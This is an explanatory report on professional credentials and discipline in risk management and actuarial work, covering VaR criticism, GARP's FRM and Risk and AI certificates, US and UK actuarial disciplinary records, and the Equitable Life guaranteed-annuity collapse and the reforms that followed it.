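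- If many banks respond to the same signals by selling, markets that used to move separately will fall together.
- After a disaster, managers can point to the VaR as evidence that they were diligent and the loss was unforeseeable.

The last of these would apply equally to a credential.

Defenders of VaR argued that it could have prevented disasters such as the 1994 bankruptcy of Orange County, California, which had borrowed money to make large bets on bonds. Taleb replied that a clerk could have seen that danger without VaR, because a fund that holds ten dollars of bonds for every dollar of its own is wiped out by a 10% fall. His point is fair for a single fund but less convincing for a large bank with thousands of positions that partly offset each other. To calculate VaR, such a bank at least has to collect all its positions in one place, where someone other than the traders can look at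 them.

Whether VaR made banks take more risk was an empirical question, but Taleb gave only examples and did not compare banks that used VaR with similar banks that didn't. Jorion later addressed the claim that VaR-based capital rules had destabilised markets, particularly in 1998, and argued that capital requirements should be fairly smooth over time. In the same paper, he cited research that found little evidence that anyone can predict volatility more than ten days ahead, which is a serious limitation in applying these methods to dangers that may be decades away.

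When Taleb interviewed applicants for risk management jobs, he quizzed them about market history, such as how bonds and mortgages moved on the day the stock market crashed, and sent home anyone who showed no interest in it. The FRM now covers some of this history. Candidates study the cases of Orange County, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and Barings, a bank that a rogue trader bankrupted. But an interviewer can ask follow-up questions, so an interview would probably reveal more about a candidate's curiosity than a multiple-choice exam would.

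### What regulators changed

After banks' losses in 2008, regulators accepted part of the criticism. In 2009 the Basel Committee told banks to calculate a second VaR, using data from a period of severe market stress. Its 2016 rules switched to expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. Several governments have since postponed the date their banks must comply.

The switch makes almost no difference if losses follow a bell curve, because a 99% VaR and a 97.5% expected shortfall are both about 2.3 standard deviations. It matters more if the tail is heavy. For a power-law tail with a shape parameter ξ of 0.5, the 97.5% expected shortfall is about 26% higher than the 99% VaR.

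For the trader who makes a dollar a day, VaR is zero but expected shortfall is about $39. The bank can calculate the $39 figure only if it already knows about the 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1,000 loss. If it relies on last year's 250 daily results, there is a 78% chance that they contain no loss, in which case expected shortfall doesn't reveal the danger either.

Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest. At the 97.5% level, it is the average loss over roughly the six worst days of the year, and one unusual day can change that average a lot. The Committee stopped using VaR to set capital but kept it for backtesting.

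Taleb had instead asked risk managers to list crisis scenarios and the loss in each, without probabilities. The stress tests that US and European supervisors introduced after the crisis come closer to this. They avoid false probabilities, but someone still has to choose the scenarios, and no backtest can show whether that person chose well.

### A voluntary credential

No law appears to reserve a task for FRM holders. Ginnis describes the credential as voluntary. GARP says the government of mainland China recognises it as a national vocational qualification, but such recognition doesn't stop other people from doing the work. The Basel rules require banks that use their own models to employ enough skilled staff, but don't name a credential. GARP advertises the employers that hire FRM holders and the degrees comparable to the FRM, so it would surely advertise a reserved role if there were one.

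No role in a bank is reserved for FRM holders, so a holder who thinks the bank's VaR is too low has no signed opinion to withhold, unlike an appointed actuary, and the bank can give the job to someone without the credential. GARP can withdraw the title for breaches of its conduct code, but unlike the US actuarial profession, it doesn't issue detailed standards for each type of work.

GARP has more freedom than the Society of Actuaries to change what it teaches. A committee that includes bankers and academics revises the FRM syllabus every year, without a delay like the one the regulators' review caused at the Society.

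### The Risk and AI certificate

GARP moved fairly quickly into artificial intelligence. When it launched its Risk and AI (RAI) certificate, GARP (2024) pointed to surveys of risk professionals in which fewer than half said their firms trained people to use AI and understand its risks. Candidates take one exam of 80 multiple-choice questions. GARP's *RAI Certificate* gives an expected preparation time of 100 to 130 hours and lists no work experience requirement.

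The largest part of the exam, 25–35%, covers how machine-learning methods work, including large language models. The risks of AI, its ethics, and the governance of data and models account for 15–25% each, and an introduction makes up the rest. These weights come from the Japanese edition of GARP's study guide, *2026 年 RAI の学習ガイドと学習目標* (2026). The risk section deals mainly with unfair or unexplainable algorithms, manipulation, and damage to a company's reputation.

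Existential risk appears in the description of that part but in none of its ten learning objectives. The closest objectives concern risks to human safety and global risks in general. Candidates don't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or work out whether a safety test would detect a dangerous model.

The governance material concentrates on finance because regulators already supervise models there. A certificate holder should be able to ask good questions about a bank's credit-scoring model, and within a few years the bank will know how many borrowers repaid. The directors of a frontier AI company would have no such record of outcomes to check before a release, and little in this exam would help them judge the risk without one.

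## What do professional codes punish, and how often?

The disciplinary body for US actuaries closed 716 cases from 1992 to 2025 and recommended punishment in 61 of them, fewer than two a year. Typical charges are missing analysis, poor documentation, work the actuary wasn't qualified to do, and dishonesty. An actuary whose careful estimate turns out to be badly wrong hasn't broken the rules.

### What the codes require

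The five US actuarial organisations have shared a code of conduct since 2001. Five of the duties in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2009) matter most for tail risk:

- Actuaries must act honestly and competently, and work with skill and care.
- They may take on work only if their education and experience qualify them for it, even if nobody has written a qualification standard for that kind of work.
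- Their work must satisfy the standards of practice. An actuary who departs materially from a standard must be ready to justify it. Where no standard exists, the actuary must use professional judgment and take generally accepted practice into account.
- They must take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their work to mislead others.
- They must report another actuary's apparent violation if it is material and remains unresolved, unless reporting would break the law or reveal confidential information.

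A violation is material if it is important or affects the outcome of a situation.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Everyone Plays a Part*, a discussion paper on the duty to report, describes a hypothetical actuary who projects that a new insurance product will lose money for seven years before it earns modest profits. The chief executive expects the board to reject it and tells the actuary to find more favourable assumptions. An actuary who agrees appears to violate both the standards of practice and the duty to prevent misuse. Disclosing the change in the report doesn't automatically excuse it. A colleague who can't resolve the matter must report it, subject to the same two exceptions.

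Such pressure is apparently not rare. In 2009, actuaries seeking confidential advice asked four times whether they could use unreasonable assumptions if they added a caveat, according to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *ABCD Annual Report 2009*. In 2025, actuaries asked what to do when managers altered carefully developed assumptions or pressed them to sign defective filings.

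GARP's *Code of Conduct* applies to holders of the FRM and other GARP certificates, candidates, trustees and staff. StudySmart's *GARP Code of Conduct*, a summary for exam candidates, lists duties to work independently of interested parties, to know current generally accepted risk management practices, and to distinguish clearly between fact and opinion. A risk manager who presented a guess about a rare disaster as if it came from loss data would seem to break the last duty.

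GARP can suspend or permanently remove a member's right to use the FRM title. It doesn't appear to publish how often it has done either, so an employer can't tell whether it enforces the code strictly or hardly at all. Voluntary credentialing bodies in finance can disclose more than this. The CFA Institute, which awards a credential to investment professionals, names people serving public sanctions in its *Industry-Related Sanctions*.

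### From complaint to punishment

In the United States, complaints go to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD). A committee chaired by the Academy's president appoints its nine members and tries to cover all the main areas of actuarial work. The ABCD can also open a case without a complaint, for example after a member reads a news article. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *The Rules of Procedure* set out the following steps:

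1. Staff clarify the complaint and ask the accused actuary to respond, unless it appears to have little or no merit.
2. The chair and two vice chairs review it. They can dismiss it, with or without guidance to the actuary, or offer mediation. If they see a possible material violation, they appoint an investigator.
3. The investigator interviews people, collects documents and writes a report. The actuary has 30 days to respond.
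4. The full board considers the report and the response. It can dismiss the case, counsel the actuary in confidence, or call a hearing with at least 45 days' notice.
5. At the private hearing, the investigator presents the findings, and the actuary can present evidence and call witnesses.
6. If at least five members agree, the board recommends a private reprimand, a public reprimand, suspension or expulsion.

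The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *ABCD Investigation Process Target Timeline* (2025) allows up to 90 days for the investigator's report. In *What to expect*, its guide for complainants, the ABCD warns that an investigation may take six months or longer.

The ABCD can't punish anyone itself. It sends its recommendation to every organisation the actuary belongs to, and each decides separately, sometimes with different results. After a case about valuations of public employees' pension plans, the Society of Actuaries suspended one of the signatories for two years, according to its *Notice of Disciplinary Determination* (2013). The Academy suspended the same person for three. In 2011 the organisations' presidents were discussing a proposal for a single disciplinary panel, but they still decide separately.

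A suspension hurts most when the law reserves work for members. Illinois requires an actuary with a recognised membership for certain public pension work. In 2018, the Academy suspended an actuary who advised many of the state's pension funds, and Wirepoints, an Illinois advocacy outlet, expected that work to end. The actuary had continued to advise some of the funds while complaints were pending. The Academy had already publicly reprimanded the actuary that January, according to *Actuarial Accountability*, its list of public punishments, but a reprimand doesn't end a membership.

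### Sixty-one recommendations in 34 years

The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities 2025* (2026) gives the outcome of every case since the board began work in 1992:

| Outcome, 1992–2025 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 432 | 60.3% |
| Dismissed with guidance | 121 | 16.9% |
| Confidential counselling | 90 | 12.6% |
| Mediation | 12 | 1.7% |
| Private reprimand recommended | 7 | 1.0% |
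| Public discipline recommended | 54 | 7.5% |
| **Total** | **716** | **100%** |

The ABCD also answered 2,056 requests for guidance in those years, nearly three for every case it closed. In 2025 it closed nine cases and recommended discipline in two. Both involved alleged incompetence and work the actuary wasn't qualified to do.

The Academy's list of public punishments goes back to 1975 and contains 13 expulsions, 12 suspensions and 16 public reprimands. The Academy now has about 21,000 members.

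From 2007 to 2011, the years around the financial crisis, the ABCD recommended discipline 14 times. Its annual reports for 2008 through 2012 don't mention the crisis or describe individual cases, so the best evidence is the notices that the membership organisations published.

In seven cases decided between December 2009 and December 2011, the published reasons had nothing to do with the crisis:

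- The Society of Actuaries reprimanded a life insurer's appointed actuary over reserve opinions for 2004 to 2006.
- It suspended an actuary for five years over certificates for life insurance illustrations, the projections that insurers show to customers.
- It expelled a member whose qualifications for pension work were in question.
- It expelled another for a crime unrelated to actuarial work.
- It also took up a case about cost estimates for proposed pension legislation.
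- The Academy expelled a member for stealing $16,000 from a retirement plan.
- It reprimanded James Stanard, who had run the reinsurer RenaissanceRe, for securities fraud in 2001 and 2002.

One other case involved AIG, an insurer at the centre of the crisis, but not its losses in the crisis. In February 2008 a jury convicted the former head of the reinsurer General Re and four other executives over a sham reinsurance deal from 2000 that made AIG's reserves look stronger. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Actuary Group Probes Ferguson's Conduct* (2008), the Casualty Actuarial Society asked the ABCD to investigate two of the five, both members of the society. Some other members had written to the judge asking for a lenient sentence, and the society disowned their letter. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2011.

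One of the 14 recommendations could still have been about the crisis, since three were for private reprimands and the notices above don't account for all the others. But the ABCD covers only members of the actuarial organisations, so it had no power over most of the people who managed risk at banks.

### Why a wrong forecast isn't an offence

The code doesn't require an actuary's estimates to prove correct. The standards of practice "neither dictate a single approach nor mandate a particular outcome", according to the Academy's paper on the duty to report. Differences of opinion about assumptions aren't violations either, though the code requires actuaries to discuss them objectively and courteously.

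For three years in a row, the reprimanded appointed actuary signed opinions indicating compliance with the state's rules on asset adequacy analysis, which tests whether an insurer's assets will cover its obligations. The actuary hadn't done the required analysis or kept up with the state's rules. The charge would have been the same even if the reserves had turned out to be ample.

More recent cases are similar. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) reprimanded an actuary after finding the documentation too poor for another qualified actuary to judge whether the work was reasonable. In August 2026 the Academy suspended a member for a year over failings that included misusing short-term claims data and not disclosing the financial effect of a departure from a standard. An investigator can establish such failings from the documents, without waiting to see what the claims eventually cost.

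The best argument for the rule is that sound forecasts often turn out wrong. The actuary Trowbridge observed that any prediction an actuary makes will prove too high or too low. Suppose an actuary signs ten sound reserve opinions a year, and each insurer has an independent 5% chance of a large shortfall. The chance of at least one large shortfall in a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the profession punished actuaries for shortfalls, those who signed many opinions or worked with risky insurers would suffer most. The others would learn to pad their estimates, and customers would pay for the padding.

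The rule also makes it possible to discipline actuaries over their estimates of very rare losses, because a reviewer can check the reasoning within days, even if a whole career is too short to test an estimate.

However, the rule gives little protection against a wrong method that everyone accepts. An actuary probably violates nothing by following the standards, documenting every assumption and reaching the same bad answer as the rest of the profession. GARP's duty to know generally accepted practice has the same weakness. This weakness matters most for a new kind of danger, because the standards and accepted practice may give a reviewer little to compare the work with. A reviewer could still punish dishonesty or a hidden assumption, but would struggle to show that an openly stated assumption was unreasonable.

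Outcomes still deserve some weight, because a run of bad ones is evidence about method. If an actuary's estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least nine out of ten will be too low is about 1%. That record wouldn't prove incompetence or bias, but it would be a good reason to review the actuary's work. Similarly, according to the Academy's paper, an immaterial mistake in one pension plan may not matter, but the same mistake across many plans may mean that the actuary doesn't understand the work.

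In practice, outcomes already have some influence on discipline. A violation can count as material because it affected an outcome, and an insurer that fails is more likely to attract complaints and news coverage than one that survives by luck. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities 2024* (2025) lists an allegation of failure to use skill and care in setting reserves, "resulting in the insolvency of an insurance company". The insolvency may have prompted the complaint, but the alleged violation is the lack of skill and care.

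It seems most sensible to investigate professionals when outcomes are bad, and to decide whether to punish them on evidence about their methods. This works well for motor insurance, where a run of bad results shows up within a few years. When a catastrophe hasn't happened, no outcome can prompt an investigation, so someone has to review the work anyway.

### Britain's outside regulator

In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a public body that also regulates auditors, sets technical standards for actuarial work and handles disciplinary cases that raise important public-interest issues. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) handles the other cases. The FRC took on oversight of actuaries after the near-collapse of the insurer Equitable Life.

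Under the IFoA's *General Disciplinary Regulations*, any person or company can complain about a member. If a case reaches a tribunal, the IFoA's *Disciplinary Tribunal Panel Regulations* require the charge to identify the conduct and the obligations it allegedly breached, and to state that the conduct amounts to misconduct. Such a charge would be hard to bring against a member whose forecast merely proved wrong.

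The IFoA imposes penalties itself, and these can include fines, which the ABCD cannot recommend. In 2009 a tribunal suspended an actuary for six months, fined them £1,000 and ordered them to take a professionalism course, according to Spence & Partners (2009), the consulting firm where the actuary had been a director. The actuary had been acting for pension schemes without ever holding the certificate required for the role. The IFoA's *Disciplinary Tribunal Panel Determination* (2024) concerned a company's chief actuary who set up a separate partnership, had clients told that it would take over their actuarial work, and didn't disclose the conflict of interest. As in the American cases, a tribunal could decide both cases without judging anyone's estimates.

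The FRC's role reduces a conflict of interest, since a profession that judges its own members may prefer to avoid embarrassing cases. American actuaries write their own standards and investigate their own colleagues. But even an outside regulator has to learn about bad work before it can act, and much actuarial work is confidential.

### Why are there so few cases?

The Academy's explanation is that the overwhelming majority of actuaries follow the code. This is partly plausible, because actuaries go through years of selection and training, and many could lose a career and a valuable title if they broke it.

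But the numbers are very low even for a careful profession. If one in 1,000 of the Academy's members committed a material violation each year, there would be about 21 violations a year. The ABCD received 19 new cases in 2025, and most cases end in dismissal. For these numbers to reflect all the misconduct, fewer than one in 1,000 members would have to commit a material violation each year.

Doctors are disciplined far more often than actuaries. *Doctor discipline by state boards increasing* (Moyer, 2010) reported 5,721 actions by US medical boards in 2009, or about one for every 130 of the roughly 735,000 licensed physicians. The ABCD's 14 recommendations from 2007 to 2011 come to about one a year for every 6,000 Academy members, and the rate is lower still if members of the other four organisations who don't belong to the Academy are counted. The comparison is rough, because one doctor can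 be the subject of several actions and medical boards are government licensing bodies. Patients may also notice harm sooner than pension scheme members do. Some of these differences would make actuarial misconduct harder to catch, but they don't show that it is less common.

The Academy's paper on the duty to report offers more direct evidence of under-reporting. In it, regulators and other actuaries say they "frequently" see work that appears to violate the code, yet the number of reports has generally not risen. The paper concludes that some of those who stay silent are probably violating the code themselves. But none of the cases open during 2024 or 2025 included an allegation of failing to report.

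Some actuaries fear being sued if they report another actuary, although the Academy found only one such suit, and the court dismissed it. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. The ABCD's chair, William Hines, told Contingencies in *A Steady Hand* that confidentiality had prevented complaints in a surprising number of situations where one might be warranted. He worries that the poor work will one day become public and people will ask why the profession did nothing.

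Confidential guidance may also reduce the number of punishments by preventing violations. The ABCD answered 203 requests for guidance in its first ten years and 1,093 in the ten years to 2025. In 2025, 31 of the 114 requests concerned the duty to report. An actuary under pressure from a manager can get advice from an experienced colleague, which is probably more useful than a punishment years later.

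But if guidance were preventing many violations, one might expect complaints to fall as its use grew. The ABCD closed 219 cases in the first of those two periods and 204 in the second, while its recommendations of discipline rose from 12 to 19. The profession also grew, so complaints per actuary probably fell, but reluctance to complain could equally explain that. The people who ask for guidance may also be those least likely to need discipline. When introducing one recipient's account of counselling, the ABCD acknowledged that some actuaries treat it as a slap on the wrist.

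Under-reporting therefore looks like a large part of the explanation, though complaints alone are not enough to estimate how large. The ABCD relies on complaints and public information. Reviewers could get a much better estimate by examining a random sample of signed opinions and the confidential work behind them. If 1% of opinions involved a material violation, a sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none.

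## How did qualified actuaries misjudge Equitable Life's guarantees?

Equitable Life, a British life insurer founded in 1762, stopped selling policies in December 2000 after a court made it honour guarantees it had charged nothing for. It is the clearest test of the actuarial model before the 2008 crisis, because actuaries held almost every position from which someone could have stopped the mistake. All four of its chief executives from 1972 to early 2001 were Fellows of the Institute of Actuaries. An appointed actuary certified its reserves, and the Government Actuary's Department (GAD) advised the regulators.

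### What the pension promised

Customers paid into a pension fund during their working lives, and at retirement the insurer converted the fund into an annuity, an income for life. The income that £1,000 buys falls when interest rates fall. Many British insurers therefore promised a minimum, known as a guaranteed annuity rate. *Guaranteed Annuity Options* (Boyle and Hardy, 2003) reports that the most popular guarantee for a man retiring at 65 was £111 a year for every £1,000 in the fund.

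If the market pays £120, the customer takes the market rate and the guarantee costs the insurer nothing. If the market pays £80, the customer claims the guaranteed £111. The insurer then needs 1,000 × 111 / 80, or about £1,388, to provide that income. The fund contains £1,000, so the insurer is about £388 short.

More generally, the cost to the insurer at retirement is

S × max(a/g − 1, 0)

where S is the fund, a is the market price of an income of £1 a year for life, and g is the price fixed by the guarantee, here about £9. The formula never gives a negative cost, so the insurer can lose from the guarantee but can't gain. Financiers call such a promise an option, and they normally charge for it.

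Good investment results, which would normally strengthen an insurer, also made this promise more expensive, because the shortfall grew with the fund. British shares returned about 18% a year from 1980 to 2000. At 15% a year, to allow for charges, £100 would have grown to £1,637 over those 20 years, and a 39% shortfall on that sum is about £635.

### Lower rates and longer lives

Long-term interest rates in Britain averaged about 11% in the 1970s and 1980s. When insurers wrote many of the guarantees, they used a mortality table designed for people buying annuities in 1955. On that table, the £111 guarantee would cost nothing unless interest rates fell below 5.6%.

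But people began to live longer, and an insurer that has to pay an income for more years needs either a larger fund or a higher interest rate. The threshold therefore rose while interest rates were falling towards it. Boyle and Hardy calculated the effect for a man of 65:

| Mortality table | Expected further years of life | Guarantee costs money below | Cost per £100 of fund at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
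| For annuities bought in 1955 | 14.3 | 5.6% | £4.45 |
| Available from 1990 | 16.9 | 7.0% | £16.53 |
| Published in 1998 | 19.8 | 8.2% | £29.52 |

An actuary who tested falling interest rates and longer lives separately would have missed most of the cost. A fall in rates from 11% to 5% with no change in lifespans costs £4.45, and longer lives with rates still at 11% cost nothing. Together they cost nearly £30, though this is an upper bound because the 1998 table includes projected improvements in mortality up to 2020.

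Insurers could have avoided most of this with a different contract. Boyle and Hardy suggest guaranteeing only the interest rate and using whatever mortality table was current at retirement. By a rough calculation, that would have cut the £29.52 to about £5.

### Why the reserves missed it

British actuaries at the time valued an insurer's promises at a single interest rate. If that rate is 11%, the guarantee costs nothing, so the reserve for it is zero, no matter how likely rates are to fall.

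Suppose there is a 10% chance that the market will pay £80 per £1,000 when a customer retires, and a 90% chance that it will pay more than £111. The guarantee costs the insurer £388 per £1,000 in the first case and nothing in the second, so its average cost is about £39. A calculation that uses only one high interest rate puts the cost at zero. Even £39 understates the danger, because low rates make all the guarantees expensive at the same time, whereas an insurer with 100,000 customers can expect early and late deaths to balance out.

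These methods were part of the actuarial syllabus, so passing the exams gave little protection against the error. The standard textbook, published in 1965, warned that an insurer could not gain from such an option and advised making conservative assumptions and allowing for longer lives, but it didn't say how low a guaranteed rate should be. Actuarial journals had published a model for simulating many possible paths of investment returns by 1980, yet insurers went on selling the guarantees for most of that decade. *Reserving, Pricing and Hedging for Policies with Guaranteed Annuity Options* (Wilkie, Waters and Yang, 2003) describes a survey of insurers at the end of 1996 that still found no consensus on how to deal with the guarantees.

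Some of the error is forgivable. Boyle and Hardy think it very unlikely that any insurer in the 1970s could have accurately predicted how long people would live. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) says that an actuary who correctly forecast low inflation and interest rates in the early 1990s would have lost credibility at the time.

The misjudgment of interest rates is harder to excuse, because rates had been near 5–6% for part of the 1960s, well within the working lives of senior actuaries. The actuaries needed only to accept that rates might return to that level and reserve for it, not to forecast that they would.

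### The bonus cut of 1993

From 1956 to 1988, Equitable sold pensions with guaranteed annuity rates. Part of each customer's fund was guaranteed, and the rest was a final bonus, which the directors set when the customer retired. When market annuity rates dipped below the guaranteed ones in late 1993, Equitable began to reduce the final bonus of anyone who claimed the guaranteed rate.

Christopher Headdon, who became appointed actuary in 1997, later explained the policy to directors with an example. A customer has £100,000, of which £20,000 is final bonus, and a guaranteed rate of 10% when the market rate is 9%. The customer might expect 10% of the whole fund, or £10,000 a year. Equitable would instead cut the bonus to £10,000 and pay 10% of the remaining £90,000, or £9,000 a year, which the customer could have had without a guarantee. The guarantee would be worth something only if the market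 rate fell below 8%, because Equitable accepted that it owed 10% on the other £80,000, or £8,000 a year.

Management considered this fair. Equitable was a mutual, a company owned by its policyholders, so anything extra for customers with guarantees would come from those without them. But The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees*, the first part of a report by the Scottish judge Lord Penrose, shows that Andrew Soundy, a more junior actuary, objected at the start. In November 1993 he wrote to Roy Ranson, the chief executive and appointed actuary, that customers might think the approach underhand. Soundy proposed sharing the cost among all the policies with guarantees. Ranson and Headdon met him and kept their approach. The inquiry found no detailed paper putting the decision to the board that December.

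Press criticism revived the issue in 1998. At a meeting of executives on 7 September, Headdon estimated that paying the guarantees on full funds would cost £1.5 billion in the worst case. Two days later he told directors that he expected to reserve about £100 million, assuming the bonus policy was lawful. GAD's actuaries disagreed, arguing that most of the contracts with guarantees promised an income first and a cash sum second, and so needed full reserves.

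Equitable considered challenging them in court, but agreed with the regulators to cover part of the reserves with reinsurance. Under the treaty, Equitable and the reinsurer would renegotiate if unpaid claims reached £100 million. In January 1999 the regulators asked Headdon what would happen if those talks failed, and he told them the treaty would continue unchanged. He had already approved the idea of a separate letter saying that the parties would cancel it in that case. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2004), Headdon signed accounts valuing the treaty at £793 million on 31 March, and signed the letter the next day. The Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, barred him from senior posts in June 2004 and lifted the ban in July 2010.

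### Equitable Life v Hyman

In January 1999 Equitable asked the courts to confirm that its bonus policy was lawful, with a policyholder, Alan Hyman, as the representative defendant. The High Court ruled for Equitable that September, but the Court of Appeal ruled against it in January 2000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also ruled against it on 20 July.

Equitable's rules gave its directors wide discretion over bonuses, but Lord Steyn ruled that they could not use that discretion in a way that conflicted with the rights they had sold. *Open goal, own goal* (The Spectator, 2000) quotes him saying that "final bonuses are not bounty", because customers had paid for them through their premiums. The ruling added about £1.5 billion to what Equitable owed. Equitable put its business up for sale, and on 8 December it closed to new customers.

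### Could anyone have foreseen the ruling?

Headdon blamed the judges, saying in Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO slams Penrose* that the Lords had taken "a very peculiar view" and found a guarantee that nobody had thought was there. He had some support, since two senior barristers had told the board that its policy was lawful, the High Court had agreed, and CMS Law-Now's *Court of Appeal rules against equitable life* (2000), a law firm's note, called Equitable's first defeat unexpected. The Lords also ruled out Equitable's fallback, which was to make customers with guarantees bear the cost as a group and was close to what Soundy had proposed.

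Still, there had been warnings. Equitable's own solicitor told directors in September 1998 that nothing in the policies would lead a customer to expect a lower bonus for claiming the guarantee. Until 1988, the company's illustrations for customers had applied the guaranteed rate to the whole fund, including the final bonus. Executives did not agree to seek urgent confirmation that the bonus policy was legal until 1998, nearly five years after it began.

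The defence also fails because the lawyers' advice on whether Equitable would win did not settle whether it could survive losing, which its actuaries had to judge. Even a 10% chance of defeat would have been 20 times the 1-in-200 chance against which insurers now commonly hold capital, and the actuaries knew by September 1998 how much defeat could cost. By the end of January 2000, Equitable had already lost in one court. In February Alan Nash, then chief executive, sent policyholders a letter that a disciplinary tribunal later found had misrepresented the company's position.

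An insurer with larger reserves might have paid the £1.5 billion that the ruling cost. *Investors see justice done over Equitable* (Hunter, 2007) reports that Equitable managed £33.5 billion in 2000, so the bill was less than 5% of its funds. But Equitable had kept very little in reserve, because for years it had credited customers with more than it earned. In 1990 it added 12% to policies even though its investments lost 10.4%. Recognizing this problem didn't require predicting the judge's decision. According to an internal memo, by the end of 1996 Equitable had overstated the value of its policies by £1.7 billion, more than the ruling would cost.

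So the defence is a fairly good account of the law, but it explains the company's weakness poorly, because managers had left the company unable to absorb a shock like the ruling.

### One actuary in two posts

*Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004) examined how the company had reached that state. Ranson became its appointed actuary in 1982 and was also its chief executive from 1991 to 1997. An appointed actuary was supposed to warn the board if the business plan endangered the company, so Ranson would have had to warn the board about his own plan. In its statement to Parliament on the report (Hansard, 2004), the government said he had not kept the board fully informed, and cited Penrose's references to "manipulation" and "concealment".

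According to the Morris review's summary of Penrose's criticisms, the appointed actuary certified the insurer's liabilities, the audit did not cover them, and no rule required a second actuary to review them. Even an honest appointed actuary could therefore have made a large error without anyone noticing.

Penrose also criticised the profession's standards. Actuaries were meant to respect policyholders' reasonable expectations, which was the issue in the dispute over bonuses, but the profession had given them no guidance on what that meant. It wrote its guidance by consensus, and Penrose thought the results tended towards the lowest common denominator. One conduct standard had prevented actuaries from criticising fellow appointed actuaries.

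The outside directors were in a weak position. The disciplinary tribunal found that they "thought they were directors of a fine, secure insurance company", because everything they received supported that belief. Penrose did not excuse them entirely. The Independent reported that he wanted directors of life insurers, including non-executives, to accept personal responsibility in future.

Opinions differ on the regulators. Penrose found that GAD's actuaries had challenged Equitable's managers but failed to follow up their concerns. Kay (2008), in *Equitable Life's lessons for the bank crisis*, gives them more credit because they asked probing questions about the company's strategy, which the board and the rating agency Standard & Poor's had not. The two views are compatible, since GAD's actuaries could ask good questions without insisting on answers. In July 2008 the Parliamentary and Health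 Service Ombudsman's *Equitable Life* (2008) announced ten findings of maladministration against GAD and two other regulatory bodies.

### Ten years to an expulsion

The profession's two British bodies, the Faculty and the Institute of Actuaries, first considered whether their guidance needed changing. They set up a committee to do this on 21 December 2000, less than two weeks after the closure (Rugland 2002, *Lessons from the U.K.*). Equitable, by then in dispute with its former directors, called the committee's report a whitewash because it did not discuss who was to blame.

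Individual charges came in August 2004, five months after Penrose reported. A tribunal heard them in November and December 2006, and the Institute announced the results on 2 March 2007:

| Actuary | Main posts at Equitable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barry Sherlock | Chief executive from 1972 | Case dropped in March 2006 |
| Roy Ranson | Appointed actuary 1982–97, chief executive 1991–97 | Expelled |
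| Alan Nash | Chief executive 1997–2000 | Admonished |
| Christopher Headdon | Appointed actuary from 1997, chief executive from December 2000 | Admonished |

The tribunal found Headdon guilty of misconduct, mainly for not keeping the board and the regulators informed (Bolger, 2007, *Equitable's ex-chief struck off*). It imposed no fines. It said it would have suspended his practising certificate for three years if the certificate had been current, but noted that the financial regulator had already barred him.

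Ranson was only the third member the Institute had expelled in about 20 years. He was 76, in poor health and had been retired for ten years, so expulsion had little practical effect. The Financial Services Authority had already declined to investigate him because he was unlikely to work in the industry again.

The tribunal did examine the quality of Ranson's work. *Is the end in sight for Equitable Lifers?* (Farrow, 2007) reports that it had seen no evidence of "any proper degree of financial analysis" behind Equitable's claims of financial strength. It regarded his failure to distinguish between policies with and without guarantees as the most serious charge. But in the reported findings, the tribunal did not punish anyone for giving the guarantees away free or for valuing them at a single interest rate. Both were normal practice, so punishing them would have meant condemning much of the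 profession.

The tribunal also cleared Headdon of failing to blow the whistle on Ranson. Hunter suggests this may be partly because senior actuaries across the industry knew how Ranson set bonuses and reserves, and none had reported him either. A separate disciplinary board later closed its cases on actuaries at GAD and at Equitable's auditor, Ernst & Young, after deciding there was no realistic prospect of a tribunal finding against them, according to The Independent's *No further action to be taken against Equitable Life actuaries*.

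### The Morris reforms

In March 2004 the government asked the economist Derek Morris to review the whole profession. He concluded in his report a year later that self-regulation had failed to protect the public. The profession's standards were weak or ambiguous, people suspected that commercial interests had influenced them, and nobody actively checked whether actuaries followed them. He also thought actuaries had too often appeared to offer clients certainty about the future, which clients were glad to accept.

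Morris rejected a dedicated state regulator as too costly for a profession with about 4,500 qualified practising members. He recommended that the profession keep running its own affairs under the supervision of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), with an independent board to write technical standards. The FRC's oversight body began this work in April 2006, according to the Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations made to it* (2006).

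In life insurance, the regulator had already abolished the appointed actuary role in December 2004. Auditors of life insurers now had to take advice from a reviewing actuary, so a second actuary would examine the figures that audits had not previously covered. Peer review of pension scheme actuaries began the same month, but the reviewer could be a colleague at the same firm, whereas Morris wanted independent experts.

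He kept the roles reserved for actuaries in life insurance and pensions. He judged that actuaries still had a unique advantage in valuing long-term promises, but saw no reason to give them a permanent monopoly if other people acquired the skill. He also found that many clients relied on trust instead of scrutinising actuarial advice, and he asked the insurers' trade association to consider how to train non-executive directors to challenge it.

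These reforms are better at catching concealment than errors that actuaries share. A reviewing actuary with access to Equitable's accounts in 1996 would have had a good chance of spotting the £1.7 billion overstatement. But in 1975, a second actuary trained on the same textbook would probably have approved the free guarantees. Morris also saw this danger, and criticised the profession for its narrow training and its slowness to learn from economists, statisticians and demographers.

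## What did risk professionals miss, and what did they warn of, before the 2008 crisis?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, some risk professionals did not see how much banks and insurers could lose on American mortgages. Others saw the danger, but their managers overruled them. Some of the largest risks built up in businesses where no profession had the authority to stop them. A better exam would help mainly with the failure to see the danger.

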